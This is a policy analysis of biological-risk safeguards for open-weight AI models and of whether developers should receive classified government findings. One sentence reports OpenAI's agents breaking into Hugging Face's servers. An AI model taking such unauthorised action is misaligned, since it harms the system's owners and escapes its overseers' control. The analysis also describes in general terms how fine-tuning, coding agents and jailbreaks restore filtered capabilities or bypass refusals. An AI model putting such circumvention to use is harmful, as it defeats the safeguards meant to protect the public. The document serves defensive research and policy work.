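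*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether an attacker who has downloaded such a model could recover the knowledge its developer filtered out. The researchers trained models further and examined their internal layers for useful information that was already there. In some cases, further training quickly restored the excluded knowledge. The internal layers may also have contained hazardous signals before any further training. The researchers concluded that current filtering practices "may not be particularly effective" and that developers should not rely on filtering alone.

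Scale AI, whose researchers developed BioRiskEval, describes it as the first systematic assessment of this risk in open-weight biological models. The framework measures what a model can be made to predict about biology, but an attacker would still have to turn a prediction into a working agent in a laboratory. The claim is also limited to "some cases", so filtering may hold for one capability and fail for another in the same model.

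Evo 2 has been through a similar test. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes using coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, to help train the model further and get around its safeguards. The paper concludes that agents are making this kind of work accessible to more people. It also says the risk of misuse was most likely low even after the extra training, because other public biological models already outperform Evo 2. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that filtering is fragile than that Evo 2 is dangerous.

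The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that general-purpose AI systems may help users restore capabilities that developers of biological tools deliberately removed. A filter that would have stopped most users in 2024 might not stop the same users if they have a good coding agent.

According to GovAI, it is still unclear whether biological models need new data on dangerous pathogens to develop certain harmful capabilities. If they don't, naming the topic would be of little use to an academic group like the Arc Institute, because removing the relevant sequences would not prevent the problem. A threshold result might be more useful, because the group would learn that its next model was dangerous despite the filtering and could decide not to publish the weights.

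### Worst-case fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. In worst-case fine-tuning, a developer privately trains its own model towards misuse to measure what an attacker could get from the released weights. This helps the developer decide whether to publish the weights, but it does not make the model safer.

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a skilled attacker could do with it. The hypothetical attacker had good computing infrastructure and at least $1 million for computing, and could collect specialist data but not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI produced one version that almost never refused. In a separate run, it trained the model to do as well as possible on biology with a web browser, using the material used to remove refusals, public datasets and its own specialist biology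 data. OpenAI made the test deliberately demanding by including some biology data that took more expertise to prepare than a novice would have.

The table compares the resulting model with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with open-weight models from Chinese companies.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is rarely written down) | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 |
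| ProtocolQA (mistakes in laboratory protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long written answers) | Worse | No clear difference from the three models tested |
| TroubleshootingBench (problems with experiments) | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, taken together | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

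OpenAI judged these results by two standards. The first was its own "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. The company had already found o3 to be below that level. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach it, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The second was whether the release would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Both findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

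The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the relative danger of gpt-oss, since Wallace and colleagues did not give the others the same further training. But if the second standard lets every developer publish a model that is only slightly more capable than the last one, open-weight models could reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter. The first standard guards against this if the developer knows where the dangerous level is.

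A developer that runs these tests most needs a threshold. OpenAI could interpret its scores by comparing them with those of o3, which its staff had already assessed. A smaller developer might find that its fine-tuned model scores 60 percent on some public test and not know whether that is harmless or alarming. Officials could help by stating the score at which they become concerned, without explaining why. Naming a topic would also help if the danger lay somewhere the developer had not thought to test. The developer would need the government's questions only if it wanted to repeat the government's test.

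Worst-case fine-tuning can cost less than the budget OpenAI imagined. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* needed only two processors, so a small developer can afford a modest version of the test on a small model. A good score on a cheap test is weaker evidence of safety, because a better-funded attacker may find capabilities that the test missed.

OpenAI ran its worst-case fine-tuning tests on a nearly finished version of the model. A developer that is warned too late to filter its training data can therefore still have time to run such tests, unless it has promised a release date it is unwilling to move.

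### Tamper-resistant training

If the test reveals a dangerous capability and the developer cannot afford to train the model again, it could try tamper-resistant training. This method aims to change a finished model so that later modifications do not easily restore the capability.

Ordinary refusal training does not achieve this. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) cites several studies in which slight changes to a model's weights removed its refusals. The RAND study that Steph Guerra led found the same in more recent models. Her account gives no model names, scores or costs, so it supports the general conclusion that these safeguards are weak but can't be used to rank particular models.

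Many open-weight models also refuse less often to begin with. In *BioTIER*, gpt-oss-120b scored highest among them at 47.1 percent, followed by the smaller gpt-oss model at 37.1 percent and GLM-5.2 at 33.4 percent. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 5.6 percent, the lowest of the 52 models in the benchmark. Better refusals would deter casual users who run a model unmodified, and a developer can add them late and fairly cheaply. They would do little to stop the people a biological risk finding is most likely to be about.

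A more ambitious technique, circuit breaking, tries to disrupt the model's internal processing when a hazardous subject comes up. *Deep Ignorance* found that it worked about as well as data filtering against ordinary questions, but quickly failed under further training, even on harmless text. It was more useful combined with filtering, because models with both protections resisted answering hazardous questions even when the prompt contained the answer, which filtering alone could not achieve. No combination withstood the strongest attack tested.

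The team also tried to teach its models false information about biological threats, hoping this would be harder to undo than ignorance. It had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and added the results to the later part of training. This did no better than filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the hazardous test. The team suspected that the documents had made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

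For models that work with genetic sequences, researchers have tried altering the weights so that further training is less effective. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, calls this weight locking. Locking made standard attempts to restore restricted capabilities less successful without changing the model's initial behavior. Attackers who understood the lock still recovered some of the capabilities, and the review recommends locking only as a supplement to other safeguards. Guerra considers tamper-resistant safeguards the ideal but is unsure whether developers will ever achieve them.

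Tamper-resistant training requires more information than filtering does. Circuit breaking, for example, requires hazardous text for the model to learn to scramble and harmless text for it to preserve. The developer can use public datasets if the subject is well known. But if officials consider the subject secret, its name might not be enough for the developer to assemble good examples, and officials would reveal nearly full detail by supplying them. From a threshold result, the developer would learn that it needed some protection but not what to protect. So if the warning comes late, the developer is left with a technique that is less reliable than filtering and may require officials to disclose more.

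### Staged and managed release

Staged release lets a developer keep control of a model for longer. The developer first offers the model through its own service, may then give it to selected researchers, and publishes the weights last. While the developer is the only host, it can monitor use, add classifiers and block accounts, as a closed laboratory can. Moonshot planned a similar release for Kimi K3.

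Managed release keeps some restrictions permanently. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues against treating publication as a simple choice between open and closed. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, suggests more specifically that developers of all models should limit help with evading the checks DNA suppliers make on orders. Developers could offer two other capabilities in the benchmark in tiers, because these have more legitimate uses. The paper also cites an earlier proposal to keep the riskiest capabilities out of widely available models, especially open-weight ones, while accredited researchers keep access after identity checks.

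As a precedent in biology, Guerra points to human genome data, which researchers can use under managed-access arrangements that protect privacy and security. Managed access is also one of nine interventions in a biosecurity strategy that RAND (2026) published in August. The strategy accounts for the possibility that any single safeguard could fail, and RAND warns that some safeguards will take years to build and test.

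In a managed release, one recipient who leaks a copy of the weights can make them public, so the safest arrangement is to let researchers use the model on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. That requires money and staff, which a university group or a small non-profit may not have. A developer could instead publish a filtered version and offer the full version only as a service, but the public version's safety would then depend on how well the filter works.

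A developer could stop before the next stage knowing only the threshold result. To restrict one capability and leave the rest open, it would also need to know the topic of the finding. Staging also gives officials time to issue a late warning, if they choose to.

### Not releasing

Withholding the weights is the most reliable measure, and the developer can decide on it as late as the day before release. It also requires the least information, because an official would only have to tell the developer that the model crosses a line of concern. A developer with no way to check the claim would have to trust the official's judgement. A temporary delay is a smaller sacrifice and may give the developer time to run its own tests or train a filtered version.

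Many open-weight developers would lose a lot by withholding a model, since publishing weights may be how they attract users, satisfy funders or contribute to research. People who would have used the model lose out too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate, CBS News reports, because the safeguards on leading closed models had wrongly flagged its work as an attack. A scientist studying disease could run into similar obstacles.

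Withholding a model's weights changes little if people can already download an equally capable model, which is the argument OpenAI made for publishing gpt-oss. A finding matters most when it concerns a capability that no public model has yet. A developer that withholds weights would still have to secure them against theft.

### Does exclusion leave a developer unable to act?

Developers without access to classified findings can still do a good deal about dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's account of the gpt-oss tests describes public benchmarks, company data and an outside non-profit, and does not mention classified information. *Deep Ignorance* describes a filter built and tested without any classified information. When public tests cover a dangerous subject reasonably well, a developer can find the problem on its own, so the secrecy of government findings does not explain a failure to look.

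The claim also fails where no technical measure would last. A developer that learns of a danger in a fully trained general-purpose model can add refusals, but attackers can remove them. The developer of a biological model may filter hazardous sequences out of the training data, but further training can restore the capability. A detailed finding would not lead to a lasting repair in these cases, but it could still lead the developer to withhold the weights. The finding is therefore worthless only if the developer would release them anyway or an equally dangerous model is already public.

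The case for sharing a classified finding with a developer is strongest when an effective measure exists and the developer can learn that it needs the measure only from that finding. For example, government testers might discover that knowledge of an apparently routine laboratory subject helps novices past a difficult stage of weapons work. If the subject is missing from the public datasets, an open-weight developer's filter would let it through, and the developer's own worst-case tests would not measure it. If officials named the subject before training began, the developer could easily remove the relevant documents, which it would otherwise have no reason to do.

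Each part of this example is plausible, but no public document shows that such a finding exists. The evidence for filtering comes from small models and multiple-choice questions. Researchers have not yet shown that filtering reduces the help a novice gets in a real laboratory, so even in this favourable case the benefit of telling the developer is uncertain.

In a second example, the government would need to share less secret information. A developer fine-tunes its model towards misuse and gets a score that looks unremarkable. Government scientists know from their own laboratory work that models with such scores give novices real help. Telling the developer the threshold score would be enough, and the developer could respond by not releasing the weights, which does not depend on any unproven technique.

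Whether a warning could arrive in time depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. O'Brien and colleagues put the gap at six to twelve months in 2025. With that gap, a finding made when a closed model launches might reach an open-weight developer that is still choosing training data for a model of similar ability. If the gap is now only a few months, as SaferAI estimated for GLM-5.2, the developer will probably have finished its main training run when the finding arrives. It would then be too late to filter the training data for that model, and the developer would have to rely on tamper-resistant training, a restricted release or a decision not to publish the weights.

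## What classified findings add to the public evidence

Developers can learn a good deal about biological risk without a security clearance. They can run published tests, read other companies' safety reports, and study trials in which people attempted biological work with and without AI. A classified warning before release would be of little use to a developer that already knew its contents, so how much an excluded developer lacks depends on what classified findings would add to this public evidence.

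### Public tests and company reports

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is among the easiest tests to run. Its biology part, which O'Brien and colleagues used to measure the effect of data filtering, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions that anyone can download. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about a Meta model that writes software, compares four open-weight models on these questions. Code World Model scored lowest at 78.1 percent, Llama 4 Maverick scored highest at 86.4 percent, and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3 percent. All four evidently contain much of the background knowledge in biology that is relevant to weapons, but their scores are too close to show which would be most useful to an attacker.

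WMDP also leaves out the most sensitive material by design. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry part, the questions cover knowledge that precedes or is close to a hazard, and exclude anything too sensitive to publish. A developer can use such a test to check whether its model has the background knowledge. A classified finding is most likely to be new to the developer if it concerns the omitted material.

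The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to laboratory work. SecureBio wrote the 322 questions, which are about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test in 2025. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 percent without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists.

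Company reports also give developers a rough idea of when to worry. The same article says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. In December of that year Britain's AISI, a government body, reported publicly that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. A developer whose new model matches those models on general biology tests therefore already has reason to worry about it.

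More public evidence may follow. RAND's *Canary* describes a joint project with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to test models before release and share the results with other AI researchers. The description includes no results yet.

### The laboratory trial

Test scores don't measure whether a model's answers help people do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of that question. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories use to carry genes.

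The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in how to use AI before the researchers assigned the groups. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

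Four people in the AI group completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which means keeping living cells healthy and uncontaminated. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at this task, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group. That gap narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but it was wider and met the standard among participants who attended nearly every session.

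The AI group also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range is 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the overall pattern a positive trend but stresses that it is not statistically significant.

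So few participants completed the core tasks that the main comparison is weak. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 percent in the internet group and 40.4 percent in the AI group. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is reasonable evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in two months, but poor evidence that they gave no help.

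Unlike a real attacker, participants in the trial did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker could have more than eight weeks, more practice with AI and better models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst case.

Few open-weight developers could run such a trial themselves. A researcher who helped set this one up says that preparing it took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work (METR, 2026). The researcher considers finding skilled people, especially those who can manage the operation, a bigger obstacle than money. A developer working to a release date would have to rely on other people's trials, which will usually have tested older models than its own.

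### Why the models helped so little

One explanation for Active Site's result is that the beginners lacked tacit knowledge, which a model can't easily supply in text. If that explains most of the result, better models might not help beginners much more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, checks this explanation against the participants' conversations with the models.

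They concentrated on a step that requires no manual skill, which was choosing genetic material from a supplied stock and a method of assembling it. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones. Only 12 of them, about one in five, went on to produce the correct result, so the difficulty seemed to be the hands-on work.

However, many participants had requested several items, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks to establish what each person used in the last attempt. They found that 27 had used a wrong combination and another four had used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 (41 percent) did.

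The models' bad advice therefore probably lowered the success rate. The 41 percent is an upper estimate of how many would succeed with good advice, because those who chose the wrong materials might also have been worse at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer poorly worded questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but there is no known published trial of beginners using 2026 models in a laboratory.

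An open-weight developer should therefore not be too reassured by Active Site's result. No public evidence indicates that government scientists have repeated the trial with newer models, but if they have, the outcome would be among the most useful things they could tell a developer.

### Novices at a computer

The benefit was much larger on tasks that people could do entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy took the written tests, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, each under one of the two conditions.

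After adjusting for differences in the data, the researchers found that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, which is about three and a half times as high. They describe novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI, but the range they give for that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio. Odds compare successes with failures, and their ratio is larger here than the ratio of the accuracies.

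On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, novices without it scored 5.1 percent, and experts scored 22.2 percent. The novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had expert scores. But on most tests the best model did better alone than with a novice, so the novices did not get the most out of it. Nearly 90 percent of the novices with AI gave no sign that the models' safeguards had caused them difficulty.

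AI did not help with one long virology task, for which every participant had received the central scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search the literature, where a model might have saved the most effort. They had also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, which makes the result less reliable. The written scores, including those for virology, come from only ten people, which is another weakness.

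Both studies used models of about the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models don't explain why AI helped so much more on the computer tasks. An open-weight developer can measure how well its own model answers questions and, with some effort, how much it helps a novice at a computer. But to estimate what those scores mean for success in a laboratory, it has only Active Site's trial, which gives a wide range.

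### What only a government is likely to know

What a classified finding could add is a matter of inference from what governments are in a position to know.

Intelligence agencies may know which groups want biological weapons, how skilled their members are and where their efforts have stalled. Public trials focus on beginners. If the groups that worry officials most have trained biologists, a developer that tests only whether its model helps beginners may be measuring the wrong thing. Unlike Anthropic, an open-weight developer can't learn about attackers by watching how they use its model.

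The United States has records from its own offensive biological weapons programme, which President Nixon ended in 1969, and from studying other countries' programmes. These may show where well-funded teams of scientists failed. Government biodefence laboratories can also do experiments that a software company could not do safely or legally. Officials can use these records and experiments to judge whether a model's answer would work, while the makers of a public test may only be able to judge whether it agrees with published science.

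Classified findings would perhaps be most useful for judging which gaps in public knowledge matter. Much of the relevant science is already published, and a model that repeats it adds convenience. A model that supplies a missing piece could be far more dangerous, even if its test scores look ordinary. No one can tell these two models apart without knowing which pieces are missing and which of those gaps would stop a real attempt.

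Outside experts have trouble judging where the obstacles lie. Before Active Site's trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. The designers also expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Government scientists with access to weapons records might make better predictions, but they could also be wrong, and few people could correct them if their reasoning is classified.

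### DualChem and secret questions

A government can also write test questions that no model has seen in training. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, some participants found questions from two of the tests posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early for one of those tests. A model may have learned the same pages during training, in which case its score partly measures memory. An open-weight developer that trains on large amounts of web text cannot easily rule this out.

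Scale AI's chemistry test, DualChem, is an example of a company and the government building a test around withheld questions. Scale and CAISI announced their partnership in February 2025. According to FedScoop, Scale contributed its skill in building tests, and the government contributed its knowledge of risks and its ability to bring experts together. The government also chose the subject. Outsiders can infer something about its priorities from that choice, but Scale has not explained the reasons for it.

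Scale designed the questions to be realistic and ambiguous because existing tests mostly used openly harmful requests. It withholds the questions to keep the scores meaningful, and it can do this without a security classification.

Developers without access to the questions can still learn from the published summary. For example, Scale expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such relationship. Any developer could check its own model for the same weakness with its own questions. To learn its model's DualChem score, see which subjects the model did well on, or confirm that a correction had worked, it would need someone with the questions to run the test. An average over other models is a poor substitute, particularly for a model with unusual training data.

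### The DES cipher

Cryptography offers a case in which outsiders eventually learned a secret and could see how much it had helped those who knew it. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher, or method of scrambling messages, that the US government adopted for unclassified data in 1977. By 1974, the company's researchers had discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

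The attacker gets the cipher to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies the differences between the encrypted versions. In a weak cipher, some of these differences appear more often than they would by chance, and the attacker can use the pattern to work out parts of the secret key. IBM's designers chose the substitution tables in DES, which do much of the scrambling, to make such patterns rare.

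The NSA, which already knew of the technique, asked IBM not to publish it or explain the tables, and IBM complied. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in a 1994 article in IBM's research journal that an explanation would have revealed a method that worked against many ciphers and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

The silence lasted until Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two researchers in Israel, developed the technique independently and published it around 1990. DES resisted it well, and their attack needed too many chosen messages to be practical. FEAL, a cipher that researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT had introduced in 1987 as a faster alternative, proved very weak. Biham and Shamir could break it with less work than trying every key, even when it scrambled each message far more times than its designers had first proposed.

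FEAL's designers might have built a stronger cipher if they had known what IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis. Secrecy was not their only problem, because Bert den Boer broke the original version in 1988, before the technique became public. Xuejia Lai and James Massey's work shows the value of this knowledge more clearly. They proposed a new cipher in 1990, found that it was weaker than intended once differential cryptanalysis was public, and published a strengthened version the following year. That version, later known as IDEA, came into wide use.

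Because IBM could not explain the tables, many cryptographers suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. For more than a decade, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the secrecy was protective or harmful. The published attack then showed that the tables were much stronger than randomly chosen ones would have been.

An open-weight developer excluded from classified findings is in a similar position to FEAL's designers. The designers published in good faith, tested against the attacks they knew and had no reason to ask the NSA about one they had never heard of. A developer that filters its training data using public lists of hazardous subjects and tests the model on public questions could be just as unaware of a gap. In both cases, a few insiders can protect their own product against a danger that outsiders don't know to look for.

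The comparison with cryptography is weaker for the effects of publication. Once cryptographers knew the attack, they could design ciphers to resist it, and users could switch to them. Publishing the details of a biological danger could help attackers immediately, while vaccines and treatments might take years to develop. A developer may also have no lasting way to remove a dangerous capability from an open-weight model.

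The government's motives also differ. The NSA collects foreign communications, so it could gain if other countries used weak ciphers. The United States gains nothing comparable when a downloadable model helps someone make a biological weapon. Officials therefore have a stronger interest in warning the developer, if they can do so without informing attackers.

A secret about AI capabilities may not last as long as the one about DES, which lasted about sixteen years from IBM's discovery to Biham and Shamir's publication. Outside researchers can test a new open-weight model as soon as it appears, and each model gives them another chance to find what the government found earlier. Rediscovery would limit how long a developer remains ignorant, but a single release during that time could be enough to cause the harm.

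DES also shows that insiders can miss things. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different technique that DES's designers had not prepared for. It broke DES with fewer messages than Biham and Shamir's attack needed. An open-weight developer that received every classified finding would still need to run its own tests.

### Estimating what a finding is worth

Three quantities determine how much good it does to tell a developer about a finding, before counting any costs:

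Value = (chance that the finding is new to the developer) × (chance that a new finding changes a decision) × (harm that the changed decision avoids)

The numbers in this example are all invented. Suppose releasing a model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people, or 10 expected deaths. Filtering a particular subject out of the training data would halve this, avoiding 5 expected deaths. If there is a 20 percent chance that the finding is new to the developer, and a 50 percent chance that the developer would then filter the subject out, telling the developer would avoid 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.5 expected deaths.

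The table changes one number at a time.

| Invented case | Chance it is new | Chance it changes a decision | Expected deaths avoided if it does | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer hears before training | 20% | 50% | 5 | 0.5 |
| It hears after training, and would probably release the model anyway | 20% | 10% | 5 | 0.1 |
| Public tests already cover the subject | 2% | 50% | 5 | 0.05 |
| An equally capable model is already public | 20% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.05 |

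The same secret is worth ten times as much in the first case as in the last two. Such an estimate is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for quantifying any one of them. Public evidence narrows the last quantity only a little. Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task is compatible with AI providing no benefit and with AI more than doubling success, and nobody knows how many people would attempt an attack.

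The quantities are also not independent. The makers of public tests deliberately leave out the most sensitive subjects, so a finding that is new to a developer is more likely than the average finding to concern one of them. If new findings were three times as serious as the average used in the first row, the value in that row would rise from 0.5 to 1.5. A false alarm would reduce the value, because the developer would give up something useful without avoiding any harm. A full calculation would subtract that loss and the harm from a leak.

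Neither officials nor an open-weight developer can judge alone whether a warning based on a classified finding would be useful. Officials may not know which subjects the developer has already filtered out or tested for, so they can't tell whether the finding would be new to it, and the developer doesn't know what officials found. Without anyone at the company needing a clearance, the developer could give officials a list of the subjects it covers and the date its next training run starts. Officials could then compare the list with their findings and see whether there was still time for a warning to make a difference.

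## Whether secrecy favours the large closed laboratories

Companies that already talk to officials can most easily arrange an exchange of that kind. Some critics of government testing go further and argue that its secrecy gives the big closed laboratories an incumbent advantage, meaning a benefit that a rule or practice gives to established firms over newer or smaller rivals. Applied to biological findings, the argument has four steps:

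1. Companies with testing agreements learn before anyone else where the danger lies, and can correct their models while other developers remain unaware of it.
2. Access to classified findings has a fixed cost, which a large company barely notices and a small one may be unable to pay.
3. Companies that work closely with officials help decide which models count as dangerous.
4. The government may then restrict open-weight models on evidence that their developers cannot see or contest.

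Stan made part of this argument about the August framework for cyber tests. Other parts come from disputes about Chinese models and mandatory testing, in which hardly anyone mentions classified biological findings. Each step of the argument therefore has to be judged on how well it applies to biology.

Officials or companies could also be using secrecy deliberately to hold rivals back, which the classification order forbids. Alternatively, the advantage could be a side effect of officials classifying a finding to keep it from attackers, because small developers have no clearances. A start-up may suffer equally in both cases, but deliberate abuse should be investigated, whereas a side effect requires an easier way of passing on the warning. Nothing public shows that anyone has classified a biological finding to hurt open-weight developers. There is better evidence for a side effect, especially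 evidence that clearances are difficult to get.

### What companies with agreements learn

A company that works with the government on testing can hear of a danger early. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them. It also offers technical staff to work alongside the government's testers. Even without a written report, they could learn a good deal from what the testers ask and what worries them, though only staff with clearances could take part in a classified test.

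Large companies also exchange information among themselves. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, and has invited other model providers to join. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks for legal certainty so that leading developers can share threat intelligence and evaluation methods. If they share freely, a laboratory's own biological finding could reach its biggest rivals but not a small open-weight developer. Declassifying the government's findings would not remove this part of the insiders' lead.

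But being an insider does not guarantee an early warning. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two models: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the national security concern, and officials had presented only verbal evidence.

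The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own weaker models and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

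Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, yet it learned of the objection from an order that did not explain it. Officials might handle a biological finding differently, since this case concerned hacking and the finding came from another company rather than a classified test. The case still counts against the assumption that companies with agreements routinely hear about problems first.

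The June order also supports the opposite claim, that government secrecy hurts closed laboratories more than open-weight developers. Officials could make Anthropic turn off models that were already on sale, but the order did not affect Kimi K2.7, which people had already downloaded. The August exemption spares open-weight developers the delay of a review.

Customers may respond by moving away from closed models. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning that if the government can have leading American models withdrawn at short notice, buyers abroad "will plan around that uncertainty" by delaying their projects or adopting Chinese systems. The article also reports that the delivery company DoorDash plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models. DoorDash plans to switch because those models are much cheaper, so its plan is not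 evidence that the June order drove customers away.

But the relationships that exposed Anthropic to government pressure also helped it recover. It got to review the evidence and worked with officials on a correction, and CAISI tested both its old and new safeguards. Anthropic could then tell customers that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". A start-up without government contacts would probably have taken longer to find the problem, and would have had no such endorsement to publish.

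Closed laboratories therefore seem to bear more of the burden of government attention and also to benefit more from it. The balance could be different for biology. If a secret biological test led officials to delay a closed model by a month, the laboratory would lose sales but might avoid releasing something dangerous. An exempt open-weight developer would release its model on schedule without learning of the danger.

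### What a clearance costs

Official figures give more detail on delays than on costs. The government does not charge companies for clearance investigations, but companies have to wait for them and pay for security staff and any secure rooms and equipment they need.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) oversees most contractors that hold facility clearances. *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted more than 4,600 DCSA security reviews in the 2025 fiscal year. The reviews and other monitoring found over 800 security violations and more than 1,000 unresolved vulnerabilities. But GAO also found that DCSA conducts less than 40 percent of its required inspections and struggles with a small workforce and an inadequate computer system. DCSA therefore has little reason to welcome dozens of small AI developers that have no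 classified contracts.

DCSA must accept a sponsor's paperwork before it will assess the company being sponsored. Jones's *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance* says that DCSA was rejecting 53 percent of sponsorship packages in March 2023. JD Supra, a legal publisher, reported DCSA figures showing a 70 percent rejection rate for packages seeking a first clearance or a higher one. These packages went through an average of 2.5 rounds. Missing or incorrect forms were behind much of this, so many rejections probably led to delay rather than a final refusal.

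Other rejections are harder to fix. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide for contractors, lists the lack of an obvious, genuine need for classified access among DCSA's main reasons for rejecting packages. A defence contractor can point to the contract it has to carry out, whereas an open-weight developer only wants to know whether its own model is dangerous. It is not publicly known whether DCSA would accept that as a need.

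DCSA says there are too many variables to estimate how long a facility clearance takes. For personal clearances, Jones reports that in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025, a Secret clearance took 109 days from start to finish, against a target of 40, and a Top Secret clearance took 220, against a target of 75. GAO has also found that agencies missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process. The exact figures deserve some caution because GAO has recommended a process for assessing whether agencies' clearance data are reliable.

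A 220-day wait is long given the pace of AI development. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the best open Chinese models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the gap is similar in biology, a developer could apply for a Top Secret clearance on the day a closed laboratory launches a model and publish an equally capable one before the clearance arrives. A large company that already employs cleared staff avoids this wait.

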